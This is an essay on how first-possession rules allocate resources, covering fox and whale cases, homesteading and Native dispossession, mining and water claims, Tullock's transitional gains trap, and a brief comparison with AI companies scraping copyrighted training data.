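# First possession, spectrum licensing and the rights to AI training data

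## First possession and how an early claim becomes a right

First possession is the rule that the first person to take control of an unowned thing becomes its owner. Law students usually learn it through cases about wild animals, but American courts and legislatures have used versions of it to allocate farmland, mineral deposits, river water and oil, and in the 1920s lawyers argued about whether it should also govern radio frequencies. A similar pattern has appeared with data. AI companies have copied a large share of the public web to train their models, mostly without asking or paying the people who wrote it, and courts and legislatures are still working out what those companies owe. Remedies under discussion include damages, deletion, licences, statutory royalties and some kind of public share.

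In the older cases, early takers mostly kept what they took, and later rules tended to confirm their claims. The cases differ in who held the resource before, what act counted as taking it, what made the claim hard to undo, who paid whom, and what later rule, if any, redistributed the gains.

### The fox and the whale

American law schools teach the rule through *Pierson v. Post*, which New York's Supreme Court of Judicature decided in 1805. Lodowick Post was chasing a fox across waste land with his hounds when Jesse Pierson saw the animal, killed it and carried it off. Post sued and won before a local justice in Queens County, and Pierson sought review. Both lawyers accepted that a wild animal belongs to whoever first "occupies" it, but they disagreed about what counts as occupying, and so did the judges. CALI's *Acquisition by Possession*, a chapter of an online casebook, reprints the judges'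 opinions in full.

Judge Tompkins, writing for the majority, held that pursuit alone gave Post no right to the fox. A hunter had to have the animal under control, whether by seizing it, by mortally wounding it while still giving chase, or by netting it so that it could not escape. He expected that letting people sue over a fox they had only seen or chased would be "a fertile source of quarrels and litigation".

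Judge Livingston dissented, at least half in jest. He thought a panel of sportsmen should have decided the question, and he retold the ruling of an emperor who gave a beast to the hunter if large hounds were chasing it, but to whoever caught it if the dogs were beagles. His serious argument was about incentives. Foxes raid farmyards, so the public wants them dead, and he argued that nobody would keep a pack of hounds and ride all day if a "saucy intruder" could take the fox at the end. Livingston would have given the animal to a pursuer who was within reach of it or had a reasonable prospect of catching it.

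Scholars of law and economics like to use *Pierson v. Post* to show that a clear rule is better than a vague standard. Fernandez, in *Fuzzy Rules and Clear Enough Standards*, argues that the case is a poor example of this, and that these scholars miss how tongue-in-cheek Livingston's dissent was. The first criticism seems right, because people can also dispute whether a wound is mortal or a net is secure. Fromer (2025), in *First Ideas*, cites historical work by Bethany Berger, who thinks the dispute was really about who had rights in the undivided land where Pierson caught the fox.

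Livingston's reasoning had more success in a whaling case, *Ghen v. Rich* (1881). A federal judge in Massachusetts had to decide who owned a fin-back whale that a Provincetown crew had shot near the end of Cape Cod. Fin-backs sink when they die and float up one to three days later. This one washed ashore 17 miles away, where a man named Ellis found it and sold it at auction. By local custom, a finder sent word to Provincetown and collected a small reward. The judge upheld the custom because the whalers had done everything possible to secure the whale, and nobody would go on hunting fin-backs if a chance finder could keep them.

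### Possession as a signal

The legal scholar Epstein (2020) notes that the early sources gave no functional explanation for why getting there first should give anyone a right. They treated it as natural law that a *res nullius*, a thing owned by no one, went to the first taker. In the seventeenth century, John Locke argued that people own their labour and so come to own what they mix it with. The philosopher Robert Nozick later asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the ocean thereby owns the ocean. Other writers of Locke's time said that ownership rests on everyone's consent, which leaves the problem of how everyone could meet and agree.

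Rose (1994), in *Property and Persuasion*, borrows a little from both theories. She treats possession as a kind of communication, in which the first taker does something that other people can read as "this is mine". The useful labour that earns the reward is the labour of making the claim clear. Clear claims let people bargain instead of fight, since anyone who wants the thing knows whom to pay. She illustrates this with *Brumagim v. Bradshaw*, a nineteenth-century dispute over land that had become San Francisco's Potrero district. One side traced its title to a man who had repaired a fence across the neck of the peninsula and pastured livestock there. The other side answered that the fence had a gap and that boats could land anyway. The court told the jury to consider whether the man's acts had given the public enough notice that he had appropriated the land.

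Rose's account also explains adverse possession, which otherwise looks like theft. Under this doctrine, a trespasser who openly occupies land for long enough (twenty years, say) becomes its owner if the true owner never objects. Rose reads the owner's silence as letting the public believe the trespasser's claim. She acknowledges a weakness in her account, which is that a signal needs an audience and somebody has to choose which one. A fence may mean much less to people who follow herds than to farmers and land dealers, and lawyers in *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, an 1823 case about Native land sales, used that difference to argue that the tribes had never owned the land.

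Intangible things cannot be fenced, so lawmakers create other ways to mark a claim. Crouch (2026) compares Livingston's hot pursuit with the old American patent rule, which favoured the first person to conceive an invention if that person worked diligently to finish it. The United States now favours the first inventor to file an application. Filing is a formal, dated event, and Crouch sees the change as reflecting the same preference for certainty that moved the majority in *Pierson*.

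### When to award the right

Oliar and Stern (2019), in *Right on Time*, treat the disagreement between Tompkins and Livingston as a question of timing. The law could award ownership at any point from the first thought of catching a fox to the sale of its pelt. If judges award it early, to what Oliar and Stern call the first committed searcher, the winner may be unable to finish the job, and the resource sits idle or changes hands at some expense. If they award it late, at capture, more people spend more effort on a contest that only one of them can win, and some capable hunters stay home because a latecomer might profit from their work. The best time is the point at which waiting a little longer would do as much harm as good. That point differs from one resource to another, and rivals must be able to see when it has been reached, since an early award saves no effort if they do not know about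 it.

Nineteenth-century whalers seem to have worked out for themselves when a claim should become ownership. Right whales were slow and docile, and a crew owned one only while a line held it to the boat. Sperm whales fought and dived, and crews often had to cut the line or risk sinking, so by custom the whale belonged to the first crew to harpoon it and stay in pursuit.

The loss from a late award comes largely from racing, in which claimants spend effort to be first and can use up the value of the prize. Oliar and Stern give the example of a fishery open to all, where each boat costs $10 a day to run. Three boats land $40 worth of fish for $30, and that $10 surplus is the most the fishery can produce. A fourth boat can still expect to clear $2.25, so it goes out, and a fifth and sixth follow. Six boats land $61 worth for $60. Each skipper made a sensible decision, but together they used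 up all but $1 of the rent, which is the income a resource yields beyond the cost of bringing it into use.

Lueck (1995), in *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law*, separates two situations that the fox example combines. Sometimes the first taker gets the whole stock of a resource, as when a settler gains title to a field and all its future harvests. Sometimes the taker gets only a one-time flow from the stock, such as today's catch or a barrel of oil. This second arrangement, called the "rule of capture", applies to things that move, and people own only what they actually take. Each situation leads to a different kind of waste. People race to claim a stock, perhaps years before it is worth using, but the winner then has good reason to look after it. When people can claim only a flow, nobody gains by leaving anything for next year, so the resource is overused. Lueck finds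 that the law tends to limit racing by assigning ownership when the claimants differ most from one another, because weaker rivals then have little reason to enter. It tends to limit overuse by restricting who may take from the stock and whether they may transfer that access.

Economists disagree about how bad racing is. Haddock, in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing*, thinks the attractions of the rule are largely illusory. Priority in time picks out a single owner, but so would any other ranking along one dimension. Oliar and Stern partly answer this. Giving a field to the best-dressed person at City Hall next Tuesday would also pick out one owner, but it would lead people to waste money on clothes, whereas giving it to the first person to farm it rewards something a farmer has to do anyway. Their reply does not justify farming too early, since ploughing a field five years too soon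 is still wasteful. Some evidence from western water rights also counts against Haddock. *The Economics of First Possession Rights to a Heterogeneous Resource* describes a rush in which claimants were equally ignorant of the best places to divert a stream. The rush itself did not use up the water's value, and investors later relied on the claims to build dams and canals. But it left excessive claims, because people overestimated how much water the streams would carry in a drought.

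### What "first" leaves out

Fromer asks why lawmakers extended the first-possession rule to patents, copyrights and trademarks, and finds four values that people think it serves. The first is fairness, in Locke's sense that those who did the work deserve the reward. The second is order, because the first person is supposed to be easy to identify, so others know whom to ask for permission. The third is benefit to society, because people get new medicines and songs sooner and pioneers open new areas to others. The fourth is rhetorical power, because people admire firsts and need almost no further argument to be persuaded by a claim that someone was first.

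Fromer argues that the word "first" can mislead. European settlers declared that they had discovered a continent where people already lived, and the label helped them gain recognition and property they had not earned. Even when nobody is lying, who came first depends on which act counts. Different people may be first to conceive an invention, to build it, to file the papers and to sell it, and when lawmakers choose one of these acts, they usually choose the winner too. Fromer concludes that rewarding people who come later, or who do the thing better, would sometimes serve the same four values more fully. She is writing about intellectual property, but the choice of act also matters for any other resource with more than one plausible first taker.

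### How claims harden

When the first taker gets a resource on weak grounds or too cheaply, the mistake becomes harder each year for a legislature to correct, for reasons that have little to do with whether the original claim was a good one.

People start by investing in reliance on the claim. They dig ditches, build barns and borrow money, and it is quite reasonable to protect them. Lueck and Miceli, in *Property Law*, put the reasoning in a short formula. An investor who might lose the proceeds keeps spending until

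f′(x) · (1 − π) / (1 + r) = w

where f′(x) is the extra output next year from one more unit of investment x, π is the probability that someone takes that output away, r is the interest rate and w is the cost of a unit. The larger π is, the sooner the investor stops. A ditch that costs $100 and returns $120 next year is worth about $114 today at 5% interest, so a secure owner digs it. With a one-in-five chance of losing the proceeds it is worth about $91, and nobody digs. This justifies leaving the value of the ditch with the person who dug it. It says much less about the value that the land had before anyone touched it, but once both have gone into one farm with one price, a reformer will struggle to pull them apart.

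The farm does have a price, and selling it strengthens the claim more than anything else does. In *The Transitional Gains Trap*, Tullock (1975) tried to explain why so many government programmes that favour an industry do not seem to leave its members better off. He argued that the gain went to the people who were in the industry when the programme began, and that everyone who entered later had to pay for it.

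Suppose someone gets a claim for free, and it yields $100 a year after all costs. If investors can earn 5% elsewhere, a buyer will pay up to $2,000 for it ($100 ÷ 0.05). The first taker sells at that price, and the buyer earns an ordinary 5% return. Then the legislature decides, perhaps rightly, that the public should never have given the claim away, and imposes a royalty of half the yield. The claim now yields $50 a year and is worth $1,000. The buyer has lost $1,000, while the first taker keeps the entire $2,000 windfall. If the buyer borrowed $1,500 for the purchase, the debt now exceeds the value of the claim, and the lender will object to the royalty too. The legislature could pay the buyer $1,000 in compensation, but taxpayers would then be buying back half of what the public gave away.

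Tullock's trap has limits. If the first taker still holds the claim, the royalty falls on the person who got the windfall, so the complaint about innocent buyers disappears. If buyers had thought there was a 40% chance of a royalty being imposed just after the sale, they would have paid only about $1,600 (60% of $2,000 plus 40% of $1,000), and the first taker would already have borne part of the cost. A buyer who pays full price during a public argument about royalties has a weaker grievance than one who bought before anyone had thought of them.

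New York taxis are the usual example of an early claim becoming a right. Kay (2004) wrote in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis* that the city could not deregulate its cabs without wiping out the savings of drivers who had bought medallions, the transferable permits to operate a cab. Even a gradual phase-out would leave owners with an asset certain to lose value. Dublin got around this problem by giving new licences to the established operators, who could then sell them to newcomers. This put more taxis on the road and paid the incumbents a second time.

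Dublin's scheme is close to grandfathering, which means letting existing users keep their position when a new rule begins. For instance, when regulators limit a fishery, they often hand out quotas in proportion to past catches. Nash (2008), in *Allocation and Uncertainty*, treats this as a repeat of first possession, with past use as the act of taking. Governments may do it to honour expectations, to reward good conduct, because it is easy to administer, or to win over people who would otherwise block the new rule. But users who see a quota coming may start a second race, increasing their catch to qualify for a larger share. Regulators can respond by counting only catches from years before the announcement. After a few rounds, though, some users will learn to expect this and build up a record before regulators announce a quota.

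By this stage the holders have usually organised, and each has more at stake than any one taxpayer. If a royalty would cost a thousand holders $1,000 each, they have good reason to hire a lobbyist, while a million taxpayers would gain only a dollar each. Lueck and Miceli point out that even without formal title, the lowest-cost users of a resource open to everyone earn rents, and may therefore resist any move to create property rights.

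### Property rules and liability rules

Reformers can leave a claim alone, cancel it, or change the kind of protection it has. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) provides the standard vocabulary for these kinds of protection. An entitlement is an interest that law or settled practice protects, whether or not anyone calls it property. The first decision is who holds it, for example whether a factory may make noise or its neighbours may have quiet, and the second is how strongly to protect the holder. Under a property rule, others can take the entitlement only at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone may take it by paying a price that a court or statute sets, even if the holder thinks the price is too low. Some entitlements are inalienable, which means that the holder cannot sell them.

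One object can fall under several rules. A property rule protects a house against a neighbour who wants to buy it, while a liability rule protects it against a government that condemns it to build a road. The case for liability rules is strongest where a user would otherwise need consent from many holders, since each has a veto and bargaining with all of them may cost more than the use is worth. Their weakness is that an official has to set the right price. An owner of the $2,000 claim above who would not sell it for less than $3,000 keeps it under a property rule but loses it for $2,000 under a liability rule.

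Calabresi and Melamed add that a government can give an entitlement away or sell it, and that the choice affects the distribution of wealth even if bargaining is costless. The same user may end up with the entitlement either way, but its first holder has to pay for it only if the government sells it.

### Training data and copyright

Training data is the text, images, code and other material from which an AI model's parameters are learned. Developers gather much of it by scraping, the automated copying of web pages in bulk. Software trains a language model by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a text, comparing the prediction with the real fragment, and slightly adjusting billions of numbers to reduce the error. The company keeps the finished numbers, called weights, and earns money from them. It can delete the texts afterwards and the model will still run, although models sometimes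 reproduce passages they were trained on. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, learns from trillions of words. Unlike Pierson's fox, a scraped page stays where it was, and its author can go on using it.

Most of this material was already owned. In the United States, an author holds copyright from the moment of fixing an original work in some lasting form, such as a saved file, without having to register it. An individual author's copyright generally lasts until seventy years after death. Copyright restricts copying but does not prevent someone from independently writing the same thing. The main American defence for copying without permission is fair use, which courts judge by four statutory factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for the work. The fourth factor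 matters a great deal in disputes over AI because it concerns whether the copying costs the author sales or licence fees. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, a finding of fair use gives the copier the entitlement at a price of zero. If the defence fails, the court still has to choose between ordering the copier to stop and making the copier pay.

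## Homesteads and the land that was not empty

Most of the text that AI companies copied already had owners, and so did the land that the United States gave to homesteaders. Native nations lived and hunted on that land, and in many places held it under treaties with the federal government. The government acquired it by purchase, pressure or seizure, then offered it in 160-acre plots to people who would live there and farm.

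### Squatters before homesteaders

Settlers were occupying public land long before Congress agreed to give it away. By law they had to wait until the government had obtained the land from a tribe, surveyed it and put it up for auction, where the minimum price after 1820 was $1.25 an acre. Many moved in early and built farms. Congress authorised the President in 1807 to remove squatters by force, but the army was too small to police the long frontier.

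Squatters worried most about the auction, where a stranger could outbid them for farms they had cleared. So they formed claim clubs, which kept a register of members' plots, settled boundary disputes and sent members to the sale as a group to scare off other bidders. According to *The Distributive Politics of Squatters' Rights*, these clubs often displaced the state, but their members eventually needed it because only the state could issue a legal title.

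Congress legalized squatting on public land in stages. The early preemption laws mostly grandfathered people who were already on the land, letting them buy it at the minimum price before the auction. Each pardon gave the next squatters a reason to expect another. The Preemption Act of 1841 covered future settlers too. Moving onto surveyed land had been trespass, but now a head of a family, a widow or a single man over 21 could do so and then buy up to 160 acres of it at $1.25 an acre, ahead of anyone else.

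### Filing, living there and proving up

In the Homestead Act of 1862, Congress removed the purchase price for settlers. To file a claim, a person had to be a citizen or have declared an intention to become one, head a family or be at least 21, and never have borne arms against the United States. The last condition kept out Confederates. Single women and widows qualified, but wives generally did not. Most Native people could not file at first, because the law did not treat them as citizens.

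The claimant chose a plot, registered it at the local land office, paid about $10 and had six months to move in. According to *Great Plains Homesteaders* (Edwards, 2024), the settler then had to build a house on the plot, live in it for five years and plough at least ten acres. Finally, the settler "proved up" by giving the land office affidavits that they had met these requirements. Some months later the General Land Office in Washington mailed a patent, the document that transferred title. Congress had in effect split the award that the judges in *Pierson v. Post* treated as a single event, giving the claimant priority over later arrivals at filing and ownership only after years of work.

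A homesteader could "commute" a claim by paying $1.25 an acre after six months (fourteen months from 1891) instead of staying for five years. More than a fifth of homesteaders did so between 1881 and 1904. Some wanted to sell quickly, and others needed to own the farm before they could borrow against it. Edwards describes Thor and Gjertru Birkelo, who left Norway in 1904 to homestead in North Dakota with borrowed money. In 1908 a finance company lent them $600 on condition that they use $200 of it to commute their claim. They kept borrowing, and in 1924 an investment company foreclosed on the farm.

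### Failures and fraud

Homesteading totals vary with what they include. Edwards counts nearly three million people who filed claims, 1.6 million who earned patents, and 285 million acres. The National Park Service gives about four million claims and 270 million acres. A federal table, *Disposition of the public lands, 1781-1997*, lists 287.5 million acres "granted or sold to homesteaders", which includes commuted claims and homesteads on land ceded by tribes. Homesteaders had acquired a little more than 125 million acres by 1912, according to Bunk's *Land Acquisition and Dispossession*, so more than half of the total came later.

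Edwards estimates that perhaps 45% of initial filers failed. The Park Service counts four million claims, of which 1.6 million patents would imply a failure rate of 60%, but it also says that more than half of homesteaders succeeded. Claims probably outnumber claimants because some people filed more than once. Abandoning a claim was not always a failure either, since a settler could sell an improved plot to the next claimant. Nelson, in a review of *Homesteading the Plains*, faults the historian Fred Shannon for counting every abandonment as a failure, which produced a figure that later historians repeated.

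Shannon also implied that between 22% and 37% of claims were fraudulent, and later writers said half. Edwards, Friefeld and Wingo checked this for *Homesteading the Plains* (2017) by going through the records of ten townships in two Nebraska counties. In the passage reprinted in Far Outliers' *Calculating Homestead Fraud Rates* (2023), they estimate that at most 8.5% of successful claims there involved fraud, and about half that under plausible assumptions. Applying the 8.5% to all 80 million acres granted between 1868 and 1900, they calculate that 6.8 million acres were lost to fraud. The low rate is convincing for ordinary farmland in Nebraska, but less convincing for forests, where timber companies had much more to gain from paying people to file.

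### The Oklahoma land runs

At noon on April 22, 1889, a gunshot opened the Unassigned Lands in what is now central Oklahoma, and people on horses, in wagons and on trains set off to stake claims. By sunset Guthrie and Oklahoma City had at least 10,000 settlers, according to the Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. More runs followed in 1891, 1892 and 1893. Each attracted "sooners", who slipped in before the start and occupied good plots. *Order and Disorder* (1993) mentions claims made at the time that as many as half of the successful claimants in 1889 were sooners.

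The waste from racing in the land runs depended on how many people competed for each plot, and patent and census records suggest that far fewer people raced than newspapers reported. When the government opened the Cheyenne and Arapaho lands in 1892, settlers left about four-fifths of the 3.5 million acres unclaimed. Allen and Leonard (2019), in *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes*, found that land quality best explains the timing of the claims, with better plots claimed first.

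The government also tried a lottery in Oklahoma, and *The Costs of Free Land* (Bohanon and Coelho, 1998) compares it with the land rush. A lottery removes the advantage of a fast horse or an early start, but it does not stop the slower race across the West, in which families moved years before a farm could pay because someone else would claim the plot if they waited.

In *Late Homesteading*, Allen and Leonard (2024) set out who competed for which land, based on what an acre is worth to a claimant after the costs of using it. If that value is below zero, nobody claims the acre. If it is between zero and $1.25, the cash price, only homesteaders race for it. Above $1.25, both buyers and homesteaders race.

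The government could have held the cheaper land until its value rose and then auctioned it. Bouckaert (1999), in *Original Assignment of Private Property*, lists three costs to the seller: finding out what it is selling, running the sale, and protecting the land until a buyer takes over. The third was a serious problem in the West, where other people were already using the land and the army could not guard all of it.

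The economist Douglas Allen argued in *Homesteading and Property Rights* (1991) that the rush was the purpose of the policy, because a crowd of armed families settling in one place did work that soldiers would otherwise have had to do. His *Establishing Economic Property Rights by Giving Away an Empire* (2019) applies the argument to the railroad land grants. Both policies wasted some of the land's value, but quick occupation made federal ownership real and allowed the government to sell other land later. The publisher's description of Allen and Leonard's *Why the Rush?* (2026) goes further and credits homesteading with establishing sovereignty "without the use of military force". That is hard to reconcile with the army's campaigns on the Plains, which cleared the way for many of the settlers.

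### Who held the land

The legal basis for all this was *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), in which the Supreme Court chose between two titles to land in Illinois. Private buyers had bought the land from tribes in the 1770s, and William M'Intosh had bought it from the federal government, which had obtained it from the tribes by treaty. Chief Justice John Marshall ruled for M'Intosh. He held that discovery gave a European power, and later the United States, the sole right to acquire land from its inhabitants, by purchase or conquest. The tribes could go on living there but could not sell to anyone else, which left them in a poor position to bargain. According to the notes in Open Casebook's *Allocation*, Marshall seemed almost embarrassed by the doctrine, but he enforced it.

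The claim that the land was empty rested partly on an older idea of what counts as possession. Fraley's *The Meaning of Dispossession* shows that the British treated cultivation as proof of possession. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius wrote in 1625 that uncultivated land should not count as occupied. A hunting ground was vacant by that test, however long a people had depended on it. The legal scholar Joseph Singer, quoted in Open Casebook, says that American land titles rest on "the very opposite of respect for first possession".

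After the Indian Removal Act of 1830, the government moved eastern tribes beyond the Mississippi and promised them land there. It also signed treaties with the western tribes, some of which were strong enough to keep very large territories. Once the balance of power changed, the treaties became an obstacle, and Congress ended treaty-making in 1871. Under the General Allotment Act of 1887, officials divided reservations into individual farms for tribal members and opened the "surplus" to settlers. Tribes lost between 90 and 100 million acres through allotment, about two-thirds of the land they still held.

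Allen and Leonard (2024) describe how one of these agreements came about. The Kiowa refused to deal with federal commissioners. The commissioners wrote an agreement anyway, changed its text after some Kiowa had signed, and still fell at least 21 signatures short. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued, but the government distributed the land by lottery in 1901, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in 1903.

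For their main evidence, they used a government compilation from 1899 to sort land cessions in 16 western states into "ceded" land, given up in a real exchange without duress, and "taken" land, which the government seized, did not pay for, or took despite open opposition. They then located every homestead and cash sale to within a square mile. Of about 1.27 million homesteads, 63% came after 1895. Among plots claimed after that date, those on taken land were 8.4 percentage points more likely to go to a homesteader than to a cash buyer, compared with an average of 77.9%. The difference held after they controlled for soil, terrain and distance to railroads.

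They conclude that the government used settlers to make doubtful takings permanent. If a tribe won in court twenty years later, the judge would find towns and farms on the land and could award only money. A liability rule had replaced the tribe's property rule, though no legislature had enacted the change. The Supreme Court came close to admitting this in 1984, when it noted that a reservation might in effect have shrunk because settlers had flooded in and the area had "long since lost its Indian character".

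The correlation alone does not prove that anyone planned this. A doubtful title makes land cheaper, and homesteaders would have been the main takers of cheap land whatever officials wanted. Other evidence comes closer to showing intent. Surplus reservation land had to be sold because the tribes were owed the proceeds, yet Congress still required the buyers to live on it, though dislike of speculators could also explain that rule. In Montana, 84% of the land that officials designated for larger homesteads under a 1909 law was taken land, but this suggests intent only if taken land made up a smaller share of the land left to open.

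*Homesteading the Plains* reaches a milder conclusion. It found a link between homesteading and dispossession in Dakota but, as Nelson reports, did not establish one elsewhere. An extract reprinted in Far Outliers' *Did Homesteading Cause Dispossession of Indian Lands?* calls the usual claim "both wrong and right". The two books' evidence conflicts less than it seems to. Most takings came before the settlers, so homesteading often did not cause them, but it could still make them very hard to reverse.

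### The case for homesteading

Defenders of homesteading point to who received the land. The standard claim was 160 acres, the fee was small, and 1.6 million people became owners, among them immigrants, single women and Black families. Bouckaert calls the Homestead Act one of the most striking examples of the egalitarian side of first possession. In the same era, the government gave the railroads 131.2 million acres. The financier Jay Cooke boasted of getting more than 5 million acres in a single grant, nearly as much land as the estimated total for fraudulent homesteads up to 1900. If the choice was between homesteaders and men like Cooke, the homesteaders were the better recipients.

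The gains were smaller and less even than the totals suggest. A free farm still needed horses, a plough and several years of food, so the poorest settlers went into debt, and some lost everything. *Property Right Acquisition and Path Dependence* (Allen and Leonard, 2021) used satellite data to compare homesteaded land with land sold for cash between 1862 and 1940. It found that homesteading had a negative effect on how the land is used today, which differences in land quality could not explain. The often-cited estimates of living descendants range from 46 million to 93 million, and having a homesteader in the family is little evidence that any of the wealth survived.

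The strongest objection is that homesteading's wide distribution of land left out the people who were there first. A fair comparison would be between homesteading and a policy of paying the tribes what the land was worth, which Congress never tried.

### Money without land

The earnings of most homesteads are nearly impossible to trace because owners sold, divided and mortgaged the land for a century, but university endowments are easier to trace. The Morrill Act, also of 1862, gave the states public land to sell and required them to keep the proceeds as a permanent fund for colleges. In 2020 the historian Robert Lee and the journalist Tristan Ahtone published an investigation in *High Country News* that matched the parcels to the tribes that had lost them. They traced about 10.7 million acres, from nearly 250 tribes, to 52 universities. The United States had paid the tribes less than $400,000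 for land that raised about $17.7 million for the endowments.

Carol Rose, in an essay that Open Casebook excerpts, gives the usual argument for leaving old acquisitions alone. Property depends on stable expectations, the original victims and wrongdoers are dead, and people who forget how titles originated can get on with trading and investing. She adds that some acquisitions are so unjust that they erode respect for property itself, and may call for restitution or at least an acknowledgment.

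The Sioux pursued restitution for longer than almost anyone. In the Fort Laramie Treaty of 1868, the United States reserved the Black Hills for them and promised that no cession would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed it. After an army expedition found gold there, Congress cut off food rations to make the Sioux give up the hills. Only about a tenth of the men signed, but Congress took the land anyway in 1877. Allen and Leonard (2024) cite a historian's figure that the 1877 measure cut Sioux lands from 134 million acres to 15 million.

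The Sioux could not sue without permission from Congress, which they got in 1920. They lost in 1942, tried again before a special commission, and won in *United States v. Sioux Nation* (1980). The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the Black Hills without just compensation. It upheld an award of $17.1 million, the value of the land in 1877, plus 5% simple interest, for a total of about $105 million. With compound interest, the total would have been about $2.6 billion.

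The court could not give back the land. The Sioux refused the money because accepting it would have meant agreeing to a sale they had never made. The award stayed in a Treasury account, where it had grown to more than $1 billion by the 2010s. The lawyers for the Sioux collected a fee of about $10.6 million. The Homestake mine in the Black Hills produced some 40 million ounces of gold before it closed in 2002, and its owners paid the Sioux no royalties.

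## Mining claims kept free, oil claims turned into leases

The Homestake mine's owners paid no federal royalty either. American law still lets people mine gold, silver, copper and other "hardrock" minerals on public land without paying the government a share of the proceeds. Until 1920 they could claim oil under the same law. Oil companies now lease public land and pay a royalty on what they pump, while hardrock miners still hold claims and pay little more than a small annual fee.

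### Mining without title

James Marshall found gold at Sutter's mill on January 24, 1848, nine days before Mexico signed the treaty that ceded California to the United States. About 150,000 Native people lived in California. Federal agents signed eighteen treaties that would have reserved land for them, but the Senate rejected them all in 1852. By 1870 disease, starvation and killing had cut the Native population to about 30,000.

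The federal government regarded the goldfields as public land, and it had tried to charge for minerals before. *Gold Rush Legacy* (Clay and Wright, 2012) describes how it leased lead mines around Galena, Illinois, from 1824 and required miners to take their ore to licensed smelters, who owed a 10% royalty. This worked until the 1830s, when smelters stopped paying and federal agents helped them evade payment or fraudulently sold mineral land at farmland prices. By 1848 the government had dismantled the system. That February Colonel Richard Mason, the American commander in California, abolished the Mexican mining rules without replacing them, apparently before he had heard about the gold. Congress later considered licences, auctions and leases for the goldfields, but the government had failed to collect royalties in the Midwest and had even less chance of collecting payment three thousand miles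 away.

The miners were therefore trespassing, but nobody evicted them. At first there was room for everyone, and a man who left his tools in a hole could expect others not to take it. After crowds arrived in 1849, miners began to meet and write rules for each district. There may have been more than 500 camps at the peak.

*The Extralegal Origins of First Possession*, a study of 128 codes that miners wrote between 1850 and 1867, found that nearly all of them capped the size of a claim. A miner could usually hold only one, and had to keep working it. In 1852 the Springfield district required work on at least one day in three during the season. Jamestown required miners to dig a ditch a foot wide and a foot deep within three days of staking a claim. Camps allowed larger claims as the gold thinned out and fewer newcomers needed a place.

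Lawyers of the time recognised much of this as Spanish and Mexican mining law, under which discovery created a title and work preserved it. Some camps nonetheless shut out foreigners. California's legislature imposed a tax of $20 a month on foreign miners in 1850, repealed it the next year after merchants and newspaper editors protested, and brought back a smaller one in 1852.

### How orderly the camps were

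The economist John Umbeck interpreted the codes as contracts. Miners were about equally able to use force, so each had reason to accept a similar share of the ground instead of fighting for more. This produced exclusive rights that most people respected without any government. Gary Libecap, also an economist, studied the Comstock Lode, a silver field in Nevada, and found that ownership rules became more precise as the ore became more valuable, first in the camps and then in courts and legislatures.

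Clay and Wright dispute that the claims were secure. They collected 147 codes, about 30% of all those written, and looked closely at the 52 from 1850 to 1852. All 52 limited the size of claims and 42 required work, but only four defined when a miner had abandoned a claim, which left much to argue about. A miner who worked too little could lose his ground to a "jumper", and jumping was the most common way of getting a claim. Their earlier paper, *Order Without Law*, concludes that the codes dealt with jumpers as much as with holders, which led to constant insecurity and litigation.

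Their explanation is that the miners were searching for a few very rich deposits. Most men dug for a while, found little and moved on, so each expected to be looking for a new claim soon. Men without claims could also vote at camp meetings, and were unlikely to let the first arrivals keep a whole district idle. The Gold Mountain district let holders leave their claims unworked over the winter of 1850, then a year later made them record or forfeit them.

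The codes' wording supports Clay and Wright, though it cannot show how often a claim jumper won. Both sides agree that the camps mostly kept violence down. But *The Economics of First Possession Rights to a Heterogeneous Resource* cites evidence that many miners earned no more than they could have made in other work, as one would expect from a race for claims.

### Water by prior use

Miners needed water to wash gold from gravel, often far from any stream. Under the riparian rule of the eastern states, only people who owned land along a river could use its water, and they had to share it. The camps instead let the first person to divert water keep using that amount. California's Supreme Court upheld a first user's claim in 1855, and Congress confirmed these rights in 1866. Later arrivals got whatever remained, and anyone who stopped using their water lost the right to it.

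A simple model in *The Extralegal Origins of First Possession* suggests why the rule suited the West. If a river starts with flow X, and each user i takes W and returns a fraction R of it, the flow below user j is

X_j = X − Σ W_i (1 − R_i)

where the sum covers user j and everyone upstream. Suppose a river carries 100 units. A mill that takes 40 and returns 36 leaves 96 for its neighbours, so sharing is easy. A miner who carries 40 over a ridge leaves 60. When water does not come back, each user needs to know exactly how much is his before he will pay for a ditch.

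### What Congress ratified

After the Civil War, some members of Congress wanted to sell the mines to help pay the war debt. Western members, led by Senator William Stewart of Nevada, defeated them. An act of 1866 opened mineral land to everyone for free, subject to the miners' local rules, and acts of 1870 and 1872 completed the system. By then men had been mining in California for almost a generation, and the western states had senators.

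The 1872 Act is still in force. A prospector must first discover a deposit good enough that a sensible person would spend money trying to develop a mine, then locate the claim by marking it on the ground and recording it. A claim along a vein covers at most 1,500 by 600 feet, or about 20 acres. The Act required holders to do $100 worth of work on each claim every year, but since 1993 most have paid a fee instead, recently $200 per claim.

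With that, a miner can dig for as long as the deposit lasts, although the government still owns the land. Under the Act, a miner who had done $500 worth of work, had the claim surveyed and published a notice could also buy the land outright by getting a patent, for $5 an acre, or $2.50 for claims on loose gravel.

Congress kept the miners' rule of priority but weakened the duty to work that went with it. The 1872 mining law required $100 of work a year on each claim, about a month's pay for a Nevada miner earning $4 a day. Congress never adjusted the sum for inflation, so a condition that had once forced people to mine or leave became a formality.

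### The Goldstrike patent

In May 1994 Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt signed over about 1,950 acres of federal land near Carlin, Nevada, to the Canadian company American Barrick Resources. *Mine Firm Will Get the Gold* (1994), a Washington Post story reprinted in the Roanoke Times, reports that the price was $9,765 and that the land held an estimated $10 billion in gold. The administration had stalled, but a federal judge ordered it to act. Babbitt accepted that the application was valid, according to High Country News' *Babbitt attacks mining's gold heists*.

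Barrick reasonably objected that it had invested $1 billion in the mine. The $10 billion was the value of the gold after mining and refining. The rent, meaning the value left after costs, was smaller, and nobody in the dispute seems to have estimated it. Even so, a royalty on $10 billion of gold would have brought the government $200 million at 2% or $800 million at 8%, spread over the life of the mine.

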